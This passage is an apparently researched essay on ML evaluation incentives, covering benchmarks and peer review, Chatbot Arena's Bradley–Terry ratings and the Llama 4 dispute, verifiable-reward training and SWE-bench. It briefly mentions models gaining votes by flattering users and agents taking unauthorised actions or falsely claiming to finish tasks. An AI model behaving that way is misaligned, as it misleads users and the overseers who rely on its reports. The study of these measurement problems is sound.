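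Researchers seem to avoid human rating more than they avoid open-ended tasks. Using model judges instead does little harm where they agree closely with people, as they did on obscure facts. It is riskier for qualities such as safety, expert legal judgement or usefulness to a reader, where agreement has been poor. A paper that reports only a model judge's score for one of these qualities may be studying an important problem but measuring something else.

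## What peer review and leaderboards reward

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where a handful of reviewers decide whether a paper gets in. An author who has beaten the state of the art, meaning the best score reported on a benchmark, can show it in one row of a table, and a reviewer can check the claim in a minute without knowing much about the method. To claim that a system writes better stories, an author has to convince the reviewers that there were enough raters, that they were competent and that they answered the right question.

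A record can also take little work to set. According to Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, researchers typically train a new method once and report its scores with no measure of uncertainty.

Submitting a paper without a record score carries more risk. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, a way to train two neural networks against each other, with one making images and the other trying to spot the fakes. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2014 paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and that one reviewer doubted it was "quite strong enough for NIPS", as NeurIPS was then called. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The reviewer's remark doesn't mention scores, so the lack of a record may not have been the reason for the doubt.

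### How much a record helps

The best evidence would be a comparison of acceptance rates between papers that set a record and similar papers that did not. The studies below cover only published papers, so that comparison isn't possible with them.

Koch and Peterson (2024) make the strongest claim, that a state-of-the-art result replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major conferences. Their history of artificial intelligence research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, is based on interviews, archives and counts of papers. They did not count acceptance decisions, and the 2014 paper shows that "necessary" is too strong.

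Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. All but five evaluated a model, and only one of those five offered purely qualitative results. They also noticed that hardly any paper consisted solely of a new dataset for an existing task, and guessed that reviewers want a new model, task or metric. These figures show that researchers are expected to measure something, but not that they have to set a record.

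Reviewers may also expect a particular benchmark. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) say in *The Benchmark Lottery* that any machine learning researcher will eventually get a review complaining that a paper left out some dataset or fell short of the record on it. They base this claim on experience, but they also did a small count of papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and had more than 500 citations. Every one reported results on GLUE, a collection of eight older language datasets. It is unknown how many little-cited papers also used GLUE.

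The same difficulty affects the best-known count of the values that papers appeal to. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main sections sentence by sentence and marked every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 98% did not mention possible harm. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed (kappa 0.45), but largely agreed about which values were most common.

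The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that appeals to performance bring success. If 96% of all papers at these conferences appealed to performance, the same share as among the most cited, then papers that did so were no more likely than average to be among the most cited. If the overall share was 80%, they were 20% more likely. An automated follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), leaves the link between values and citations to future work. "Quantitative evidence" can include averages of human ratings, so the 85% does not show a preference for automatic scores.

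Professional reward is a plausible reason for researchers to choose scored tasks. In one clear example, a reviewer demanded BLEU scores from a translation paper. But no one has measured how much such scores affect a paper's chance of acceptance.

### What a ranking leaves out

Church complained in 2017 that the literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard", in which publication depends on numbers and little else. He has since blamed much of this on conferences that use software to assign papers to reviewers. An author who can't count on an expert or sympathetic reader needs an argument that would persuade anyone, such as a record score. This is one veteran's opinion, but others share the complaint. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, describe a growing obsession with results tables in computational linguistics.

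Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarks narrow a field's aims. In most sciences, researchers weigh a new contribution over several years by many standards, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much it explains. With a benchmark, they can judge it quickly by one standard, usually accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these graphs.

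The narrowing became visible after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson argue that from then on, the "safest career choice" was to start from the current record holder and improve it slightly. They estimate that publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew very quickly from 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop in which benchmarks reward accuracy, large neural networks are the most accurate, and researchers have more trouble judging these networks in any other way because they are hard to understand.

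However, Koch and Peterson also credit larger datasets, faster chips and money from technology companies. Their counts can't show how much benchmarks contributed apart from these other causes, and researchers would have moved to a much better method under almost any system of evaluation.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, borrow a concept from economics to describe what leaderboards omit. Utility is the benefit that someone gets from a product. A leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy alone, and they treat it as a consumer that cares only about rank. People who use the systems also care about the running cost and about robustness, or how well a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs. In symbols,

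U(leaderboard) = g(rank),

U(user) = h(accuracy, cost, robustness, …).

A gain in accuracy is always worth something to a user, but it improves a system's leaderboard rank only if the system overtakes a rival. Suppose a simple statistical method scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the record holder, a very large model, 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% might suit many users best, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Researchers build such models for other reasons. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the model it imitates, and keeps 97% of BERT's measured language ability.

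Most leaderboards left out model size, speed and energy use when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wrote, even though researchers often praised efficiency in their papers. A program can easily measure all three, so the lack of an automatic score doesn't explain the omission. Ranking models by a single number can therefore draw effort away from other automatic measures as well as from human judgement.

### A model of project choice

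A simple model brings these incentives together. A researcher has a budget B, and each iteration costs c, so the budget buys n = B/c iterations, rounded down. Each iteration has a chance p of producing a publishable result, and such a result brings credit v, which is lower if reviewers tend to reject that kind of work. If the iterations are independent and the researcher stops at the first success, the expected credit is

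E = v · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

The values below are illustrative. The researcher has $6,000, and each iteration uses $100 of computing. On a scored task, that buys 60 iterations. On a judged task, each iteration also needs the 780 votes that would reliably detect a 55% preference, at the $585 estimated earlier for text generation, so the budget buys only eight. Let p be 5% and v be 1 for both tasks. Then

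scored task: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95,

judged task: 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34.

This researcher's expected credit is nearly three times as high for the scored task, even though the researcher has no preference for numbers and the reviewers treat both kinds of result alike. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Scored task | Judged task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.34 |
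| Reviewers give a judged result half the credit | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Iterations on both tasks succeed 30% of the time | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Iterations on the scored task succeed only 0.5% of the time | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| A judged result earns three times the credit | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| A sponsor pays the judges, but there is time for only 26 rounds | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| A model judge guides development and people judge once at the end | 0.95 | 0.90 |

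Two of these changes make the judged task the better choice. One is a crowded leaderboard, where so many strong groups compete that a new record is very unlikely. This changes the choice once the chance of success per iteration on the scored task falls below about 0.7%. The other is giving a judged result more credit than a scored one, but it has to receive at least 2.8 times as much to make up for the lost iterations.

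The gap nearly vanishes when success is likely, because eight attempts are then almost as good as 60. When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, E is close to v · n · p, and the scored task's advantage approaches the ratio of iterations, 60/8 = 7.5. Difficulty and expensive feedback are not entirely separate explanations for avoidance, because expensive judging is a greater disadvantage on harder problems.

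In the sponsor's row, judging is free but still limited to one round a week for half a year. The expected credit rises from 0.34 to 0.74, which is still below that of the scored task. With a model judge, at $22 per comparison, the budget pays for 44 iterations and one human evaluation. The expected credit is then 0.90 if people always confirm the improvement the model judge found. If they confirm it only 80% of the time, the expected credit falls to 0.72, about twice the 0.34 expected when the researcher pays for human judging throughout.

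The model leaves out much that matters to real researchers, including curiosity, training and what their colleagues work on. It also treats every record as real progress, an assumption that defenders of benchmarks have to justify.

### The case for benchmarks

Without benchmarks, people can easily end up judging research by reputation. Koch and Peterson quote a history of a DARPA computing programme in which managers who lacked the expertise to judge the research relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create the expert systems of that period, recalled that students of a few of the field's founders belonged to an "in" group for funding.

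In one of DARPA's early speech contests, in 1987, a statistical method from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University at transcribing speech. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method won clearly. John Makhoul, who helped build it, recalls that linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". The score was crude, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Similarly, machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to overcome the stigma around neural networks.

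Benchmarks also let researchers build on each other's work with little coordination. Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open challenges "frictionless reproducibility". A newcomer can download all three and show that a method works without knowing anyone in the field. In a reply to Donoho quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, Benjamin Recht agrees that this makes research faster but points out a drawback. He compares the field to a huge search that concentrates on goals where climbing in small steps is possible "and ignores those where it isn't". This is close to the hypothesis that researchers avoid tasks without an automatic score.

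Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with authors from companies rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. This fits the view that openness is limited because setting records increasingly requires resources that outsiders lack, although companies may simply have hired more of the leading researchers.

A more technical worry is that researchers keep trying changes until one seems to work. If a worthless change has a 2% chance of appearing to set a record, 60 such changes have a 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70% chance of producing at least one false record. Dehghani and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that someone who sees the scores of many systems can exploit them to inflate the next score. After i scores on a test set of N examples, the possible inflation is on the order of √(i/N), which is roughly ten percentage points for 100 scores and 10,000 examples.

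In practice the damage seems to be much smaller. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle classification contests, in which systems sort examples into categories. As in the ARC Prize, a public part of each test set gave the scores shown during the contest, and a private part decided the final ranking. If contestants have tuned their systems to quirks of the public part, the systems should do worse on the private part. The team therefore measured

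gap = error on the private part − error on the public part.

Most contests showed little or no gap, and even among the best submissions it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or test sets whose public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes more generally that benchmarks worked even though they broke the statistical rule of keeping test data locked away.

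This is the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks, and it answers a common criticism. A gap of under one point could still decide the order of two nearly equal systems, but it can't explain years of steady improvement. However, the study covers only fresh examples of the same task, so a ranking may not carry over to a different task meant to measure the same ability.

Dehghani and colleagues tested how the choice of tasks affects model rankings on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that researchers usually average into one score. They ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and six different models came first, depending on the selection. In a similar analysis of 32 models on 19 vision tasks, the rankings on single tasks had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. Without ties, that means the two rankings put about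 80% of pairs of models in the same order. A record therefore shows that a method is good at a particular selection of tasks, and an equally reasonable selection might have produced a different winner.

Human evaluation doesn't escape this problem, because, as Dehghani and colleagues note, choosing different annotators can also change how systems compare.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks helped produce modern AI, but argue that they mainly identified ideas that other people had kept working on. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and received little attention for years while other methods did better on benchmarks, but it later powered voice assistants. Examples like this only include ideas that eventually succeeded, so they can't show how many good ideas were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their case to protecting species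 before anyone knows which ones will matter.

### Proposals for reform

Criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The team found these by following citations from well-known critiques, so the review doesn't show how common such views are among researchers. It advises caution and leaves remedies to later work.

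Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed in 2020 that leaderboards require every entry to report its size, speed and energy use, so that users could rank the systems by their own priorities. A few leaderboards and contests already did part of this, including one that limited how much memory a system could use. The change would widen what leaderboards measure but do little for tasks that need human judges.

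Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to change how they select papers. A conference could keep several rankings, for example one for novelty and another for benchmark performance, and accept the top papers from each, instead of combining all the reviewers' marks into one ranking. It could draw lots among papers of nearly equal merit, which would reduce the influence of any shortcut that many reviewers share. It could also treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a paper might be opening a new direction. Lotfi and colleagues also call for long-term funding and for venues that protect work with no accepted measure of success.

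In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asks authors to state an idea about how learning systems work, predict a visible pattern it implies, and design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two examples. If the idea behind mixup is right, the network's output should change smoothly as one example turns into the other. Reviewers would judge whether the prediction was clear and the test fair, and would not reject a paper mainly because it set no record. This would help researchers without much computing power, since reviewers often mistake size and complexity for depth. But a program can measure most of the patterns he describes, so his reform would reduce the influence of leaderboards more than the preference for tasks with an automatic score.

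Some venues have adopted parts of these ideas. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on correctness and significance, without requiring novelty or a benchmark gain. ICML has a track for position papers, where critics of evaluation can publish. In 2026 it also began awarding reviewers gold and silver designations for the quality of their reviews. Lotfi and colleagues cite precedents in research funding and hiring for lotteries and similar schemes, but they name no machine learning conference that has tried them.

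In the model above, these reforms raise v, the credit for a result without a record, but do not change the cost of judging or the number of iterations. They could be enough for theory or criticism, which need no judges. For a task that people have to score, the added credit would still have to make up for the loss of 52 of 60 iterations. Lotfi and colleagues give no figures on whether researchers have submitted more human-judged work to the venues that changed their rules.

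## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two AI chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. It has no automatic score, but the largest AI companies have competed hard to lead its ranking. That makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that researchers avoid human evaluation.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question or request. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can keep chatting with both models before choosing one, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

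In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they asked for pairwise comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to get many different people to apply one marking scheme. They also let users write their own prompts, so people ask what they want to know and there is no fixed test for a model to memorise.

### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would flatter a model that had met only weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength ξ and predicts that

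P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A computer searches for the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Ignoring ties and some weighting, each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. As with the TrueSkill ratings in BASALT, the strengths can be used to compare two models that were never paired in a vote. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds that A wins are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A is predicted to beat C 69% of the time.

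The leaderboard converts these strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If R is a model's rating, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text, with a rating of 1,527. The table compares it with four other models. The last column applies the earlier power calculation, in which detecting a 55% preference required 780 votes.

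| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Chance that Gemini 4 Carbon wins | Direct votes needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% | 19,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 53% | 2,400 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% | 820 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% | 22 |

The leading models are close enough that voters would often prefer the 15th to the first. Arena can rank them only because it has so many votes. The text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so the average model had been in about 43,000 comparisons.

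### From student project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started collecting votes in April 2023 as part of the research group LMSYS. The figures below come from Chiang and colleagues, the milestones on the company blog (Arena, 2026), Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months*, and the November leaderboard.

| Date | Votes | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 240,000 | 50 | text |
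| April 2025 | over 3 million | over 400 | whole site |
| June 2026 | over 82 million | not given | whole site |
| November 2026 | 9.2 million | 427 | text only |

By then the site also had rankings for images, video, web design and search, which is why the June 2026 total is much larger than the November total for text.

Chatbot Arena got its own website in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The following April the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and the site had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. By June 2026 it had more than ten million. In September 2025 the company began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks, and to other businesses. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026)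 reports that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

AI companies still watch the ranking closely. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that they consult it before releases and product decisions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models on 17 of the first 26 days of October. These listings are weak evidence that developers compete for rank, because Arena can add a public model with little effort from its developer. The 300 or more unreleased models that Arena had tested by April 2025 are better evidence, because developers had to submit those themselves.

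A model can be a leading one without ranking first on Arena. No OpenAI model was among the top 15 for text in November 2026, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September.

### Why companies entered

Arena doesn't pay for its human judgements. Visitors can use dozens of leading models for free, and they want the answers they are comparing. The text votes alone would have cost about $6.9 million at the 75 cents per comparison estimated earlier for paid readers. BASALT also asked for volunteers, but few people had any use for a video of an agent trying to build a house.

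Results also arrive quickly. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the site gained an average of about 6,000 votes a day. A model that appeared in a tenth of the comparisons would have collected 2,000 votes in three or four days. At the time, that was enough for Arena to publish the score of a model it had tested before release. Against opponents of similar strength, a rating based on 2,000 votes has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is too wide to separate adjacent models at the top of the leaderboard, but it can show whether a substantial change to a model helped.

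Entering Chatbot Arena takes little work for a company that already has a chatbot, and the result is a single number that people outside the field can understand. The reward for a high score can be large. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Arena therefore supports four of the rival explanations for avoidance: slow feedback, cost, obscurity and lack of professional reward. It removed all four obstacles at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It weakens the view that researchers want objective figures for their own sake, because the votes are opinions from anonymous people who follow no written criteria. Companies may still like having one number, whatever it is based on. Arena provides little evidence about difficulty as an explanation, since its entrants were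 building chatbots anyway.

It is also better evidence about companies than about academic researchers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no unreleased models from academic laboratories on the site between January and March 2025. And a company that sells a chatbot has an unusually direct interest in whether people like its answers.

The Loebner Prize, an earlier conversation contest first held in 1991, also relied on human judges. They typed messages to programs and to hidden people, and tried to tell them apart. Six programs took part in the first contest, and later finals usually had four. The contest gave entrants one result a year and had little standing among researchers, many of whom thought it rewarded tricks. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Hugh Loebner to stop holding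 it. The last contest took place in 2019.

Amazon's Alexa Prize, which began in 2016, attracted much more interest. University teams built programs that chatted with users of Amazon's voice assistant, and the users rated each conversation from one to five stars. More than 100 teams applied for the first contest, and Amazon accepted fewer than 20. As with Arena, a large public supplied ratings continuously. But Amazon also gave many teams $100,000 to take part and offered the winners $500,000, so the ratings alone can't explain why so many teams applied.

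### Private tests and the Llama 4 dispute

Some companies competed so hard on Arena that critics questioned the ranking. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under code names. They could then publish only the best version's score. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 such versions on the main text leaderboard. By comparison, BASALT's teams averaged fewer than two attempts at each task.

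Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a company submits N identical copies of a model with true rating R, and each measured rating has a standard error s. The highest rating will on average be

R + c_N · s,

where c_N is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With 3,000 votes per copy against similar opponents, s is about 6 points, so luck alone would add about 13 points to the best of 27. In November 2026, 13 extra points would have lifted the model in eighth place to third.

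Singh and colleagues published much larger figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 from twenty in a later passage. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and it pointed out that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. The calculation above supports Arena on how much luck raises a score.

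However, the versions companies test differ from each other, and choosing the one voters like best can produce a lasting gain. Arena considers this useful because it helps companies find their best model. That is true only to the extent that Arena's voters want what other users want. Singh and colleagues found that a released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

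Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' scores each had a margin of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

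The two sides disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, said that only some companies knew they could test many versions. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised to state the rule more clearly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. It did not promise to publish every private score, which was the critics' first recommendation.

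Companies can also learn from the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To see how much such data might help, they trained three copies of a small model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, a model judge found that the copies beat or matched an older Meta model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

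Arena objected that this experiment used no human votes. But ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, so training on Arena conversations probably improves a model's score on the real leaderboard too, though by an unknown amount.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. That score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They changed their rules, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tested the public version, which came 32nd.

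### Length, style and changing questions

The published comparisons showed that the experimental Llama 4 model often wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The operators already knew that style affected votes, and in August 2024 they had introduced a correction. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A − γz)).

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ measures how strongly voters favour length. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The fit estimates these effects together with the models' strengths, so the strengths no longer include the average advantage of writing more.

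Suppose γ is 0.25 and A's answers are always one unit of z longer than its opponents'. If A and B are otherwise equal, voters will prefer A 56% of the time. Without the correction, A would gain about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 15th place in November 2026. When the operators first applied the correction, length had the largest effect. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

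The correction can't show why people prefer longer answers. If some answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction removes credit for real quality. It also covers only features that a program can count, so a model can still gain votes by flattering its users.

Arena found two more biases in 2026, after it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, much as model judges can favour an answer because of its position. Models also did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

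Changes in what people ask are harder to correct. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025. Of the 243 public models they studied, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. A model that was good at Russian but left the site early would have a rating based mostly on English prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula still places it on the same scale as newer models, although it was never tested on the prompts they received.

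Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks. The ranking uses signals such as whether users download the resulting file, express disapproval or have to try again. For one signal, the reliability of an agent's computer commands, a model judges whether each failure was the agent's fault. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A visitor might compare two short answers in a minute, but would need much longer to discover that an agent had deleted the wrong file or skipped a test.

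## Coding and mathematics, where the automatic check is also the training signal

The Minecraft diamond contest used rewards both to rank agents and to train them. Developers of language models now use automatic checks for both purposes, mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known one or run code against tests. Researchers call training with these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It makes checkable tasks more valuable to work on, because developers can use the check to improve a model as well as to measure it.

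### How a check trains a model

One round of training on a single problem has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25.
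4. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

In symbols, if the answers to problem x are y₁ to y_K with rewards r₁ to r_K and average r̄, the weights θ move in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log P_θ(yᵢ | x),

where P_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ, and ∇ marks the change in weights that raises its logarithm fastest.

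Nobody has to show the model a good solution, but it must find one occasionally. If all eight answers fail, every rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing; the same happens if all eight pass. When each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For eight answers this is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, but only 8% if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

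The method also needs many verdicts. A single pass through 10,000 problems, with eight answers each, takes 80,000. At the rates assumed earlier for paid readers, three minutes and 75 cents a verdict, people would need 4,000 hours and $60,000, and training would have to wait. A program can often check an answer in seconds. Slow feedback was already a reason to avoid human judges when researchers changed systems by hand, and it matters far more when software changes a system thousands of times.

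Kim points out in *Rethinking verifiability* that some tasks come with their own check, while others can be checked only with extra information. A coding task may include its tests, so a model can use them on the problem it is solving. A program that checks answers to a competition mathematics problem needs the answer key. Developers have keys for old problems and hope that what a model learns from those problems carries over to new ones.

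### Wei's claim about verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his account, training works best under five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution
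- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the verdict closely follows the solution's real quality
- solutions can be ranked by degree, not only passed or failed

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and builds on the best. It worked on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. That puzzle meets all five conditions, while building a village house in Minecraft meets hardly any of them.

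Recent mathematics fits the claim well. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, but a computer cannot check an ordinary written proof until somebody translates it into a language like Lean.

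Even here, the automatic check doesn't cover everything. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but physicists have to decide whether that statement accurately represents the theory they care about.

Games with a built-in result provide similar evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

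Wei also points out that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if researchers mostly build checkable benchmarks, most of the benchmarks that AI solves will be checkable even if AI is improving just as fast at everything else. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and he thinks that others would struggle to become popular. This is close to the hypothesis that researchers avoid benchmarks without an automatic score. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because it became popular even though its voters need not agree on what a good answer is.

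The claim of proportionality fails a simple test. Terminal-Bench 4 consists of computing jobs with hidden automatic checks, while much of the grading on FrontierCode 1.1 concerns code quality. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), a report on a coding model, lists scores for the open model Kimi K3 of 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4 and 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1, so the more checkable tasks were harder for Kimi K3. The designers of each benchmark chose how hard to make it, so this doesn't show that checks are useless for training, but it does show that verifiability alone cannot predict difficulty. A proper test would compare tasks that people find equally hard and that models had seen equally often in their training text.

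Wei's clause about solvable tasks also makes his prediction hard to refute. If a checkable task remains unsolved, he can say it was not yet solvable.

Wei's most useful point for choosing research problems is that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for a program. People disagree about how far this can go. Wei grants that checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that testing a new diet takes years. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of the disagreement between its author and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify.

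### What maintainers thought of code that passed

SWE-bench tests whether a model can make real repairs to open-source software. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that somebody had already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The model sees the issue and the old code, and writes a patch to resolve the issue. A program then runs two groups of tests, and the patch has to pass all of them. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works.

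In real projects, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, reviews a patch before merging it into the main version. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this review with the automatic check. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest from 2025. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI had selected in 2024. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

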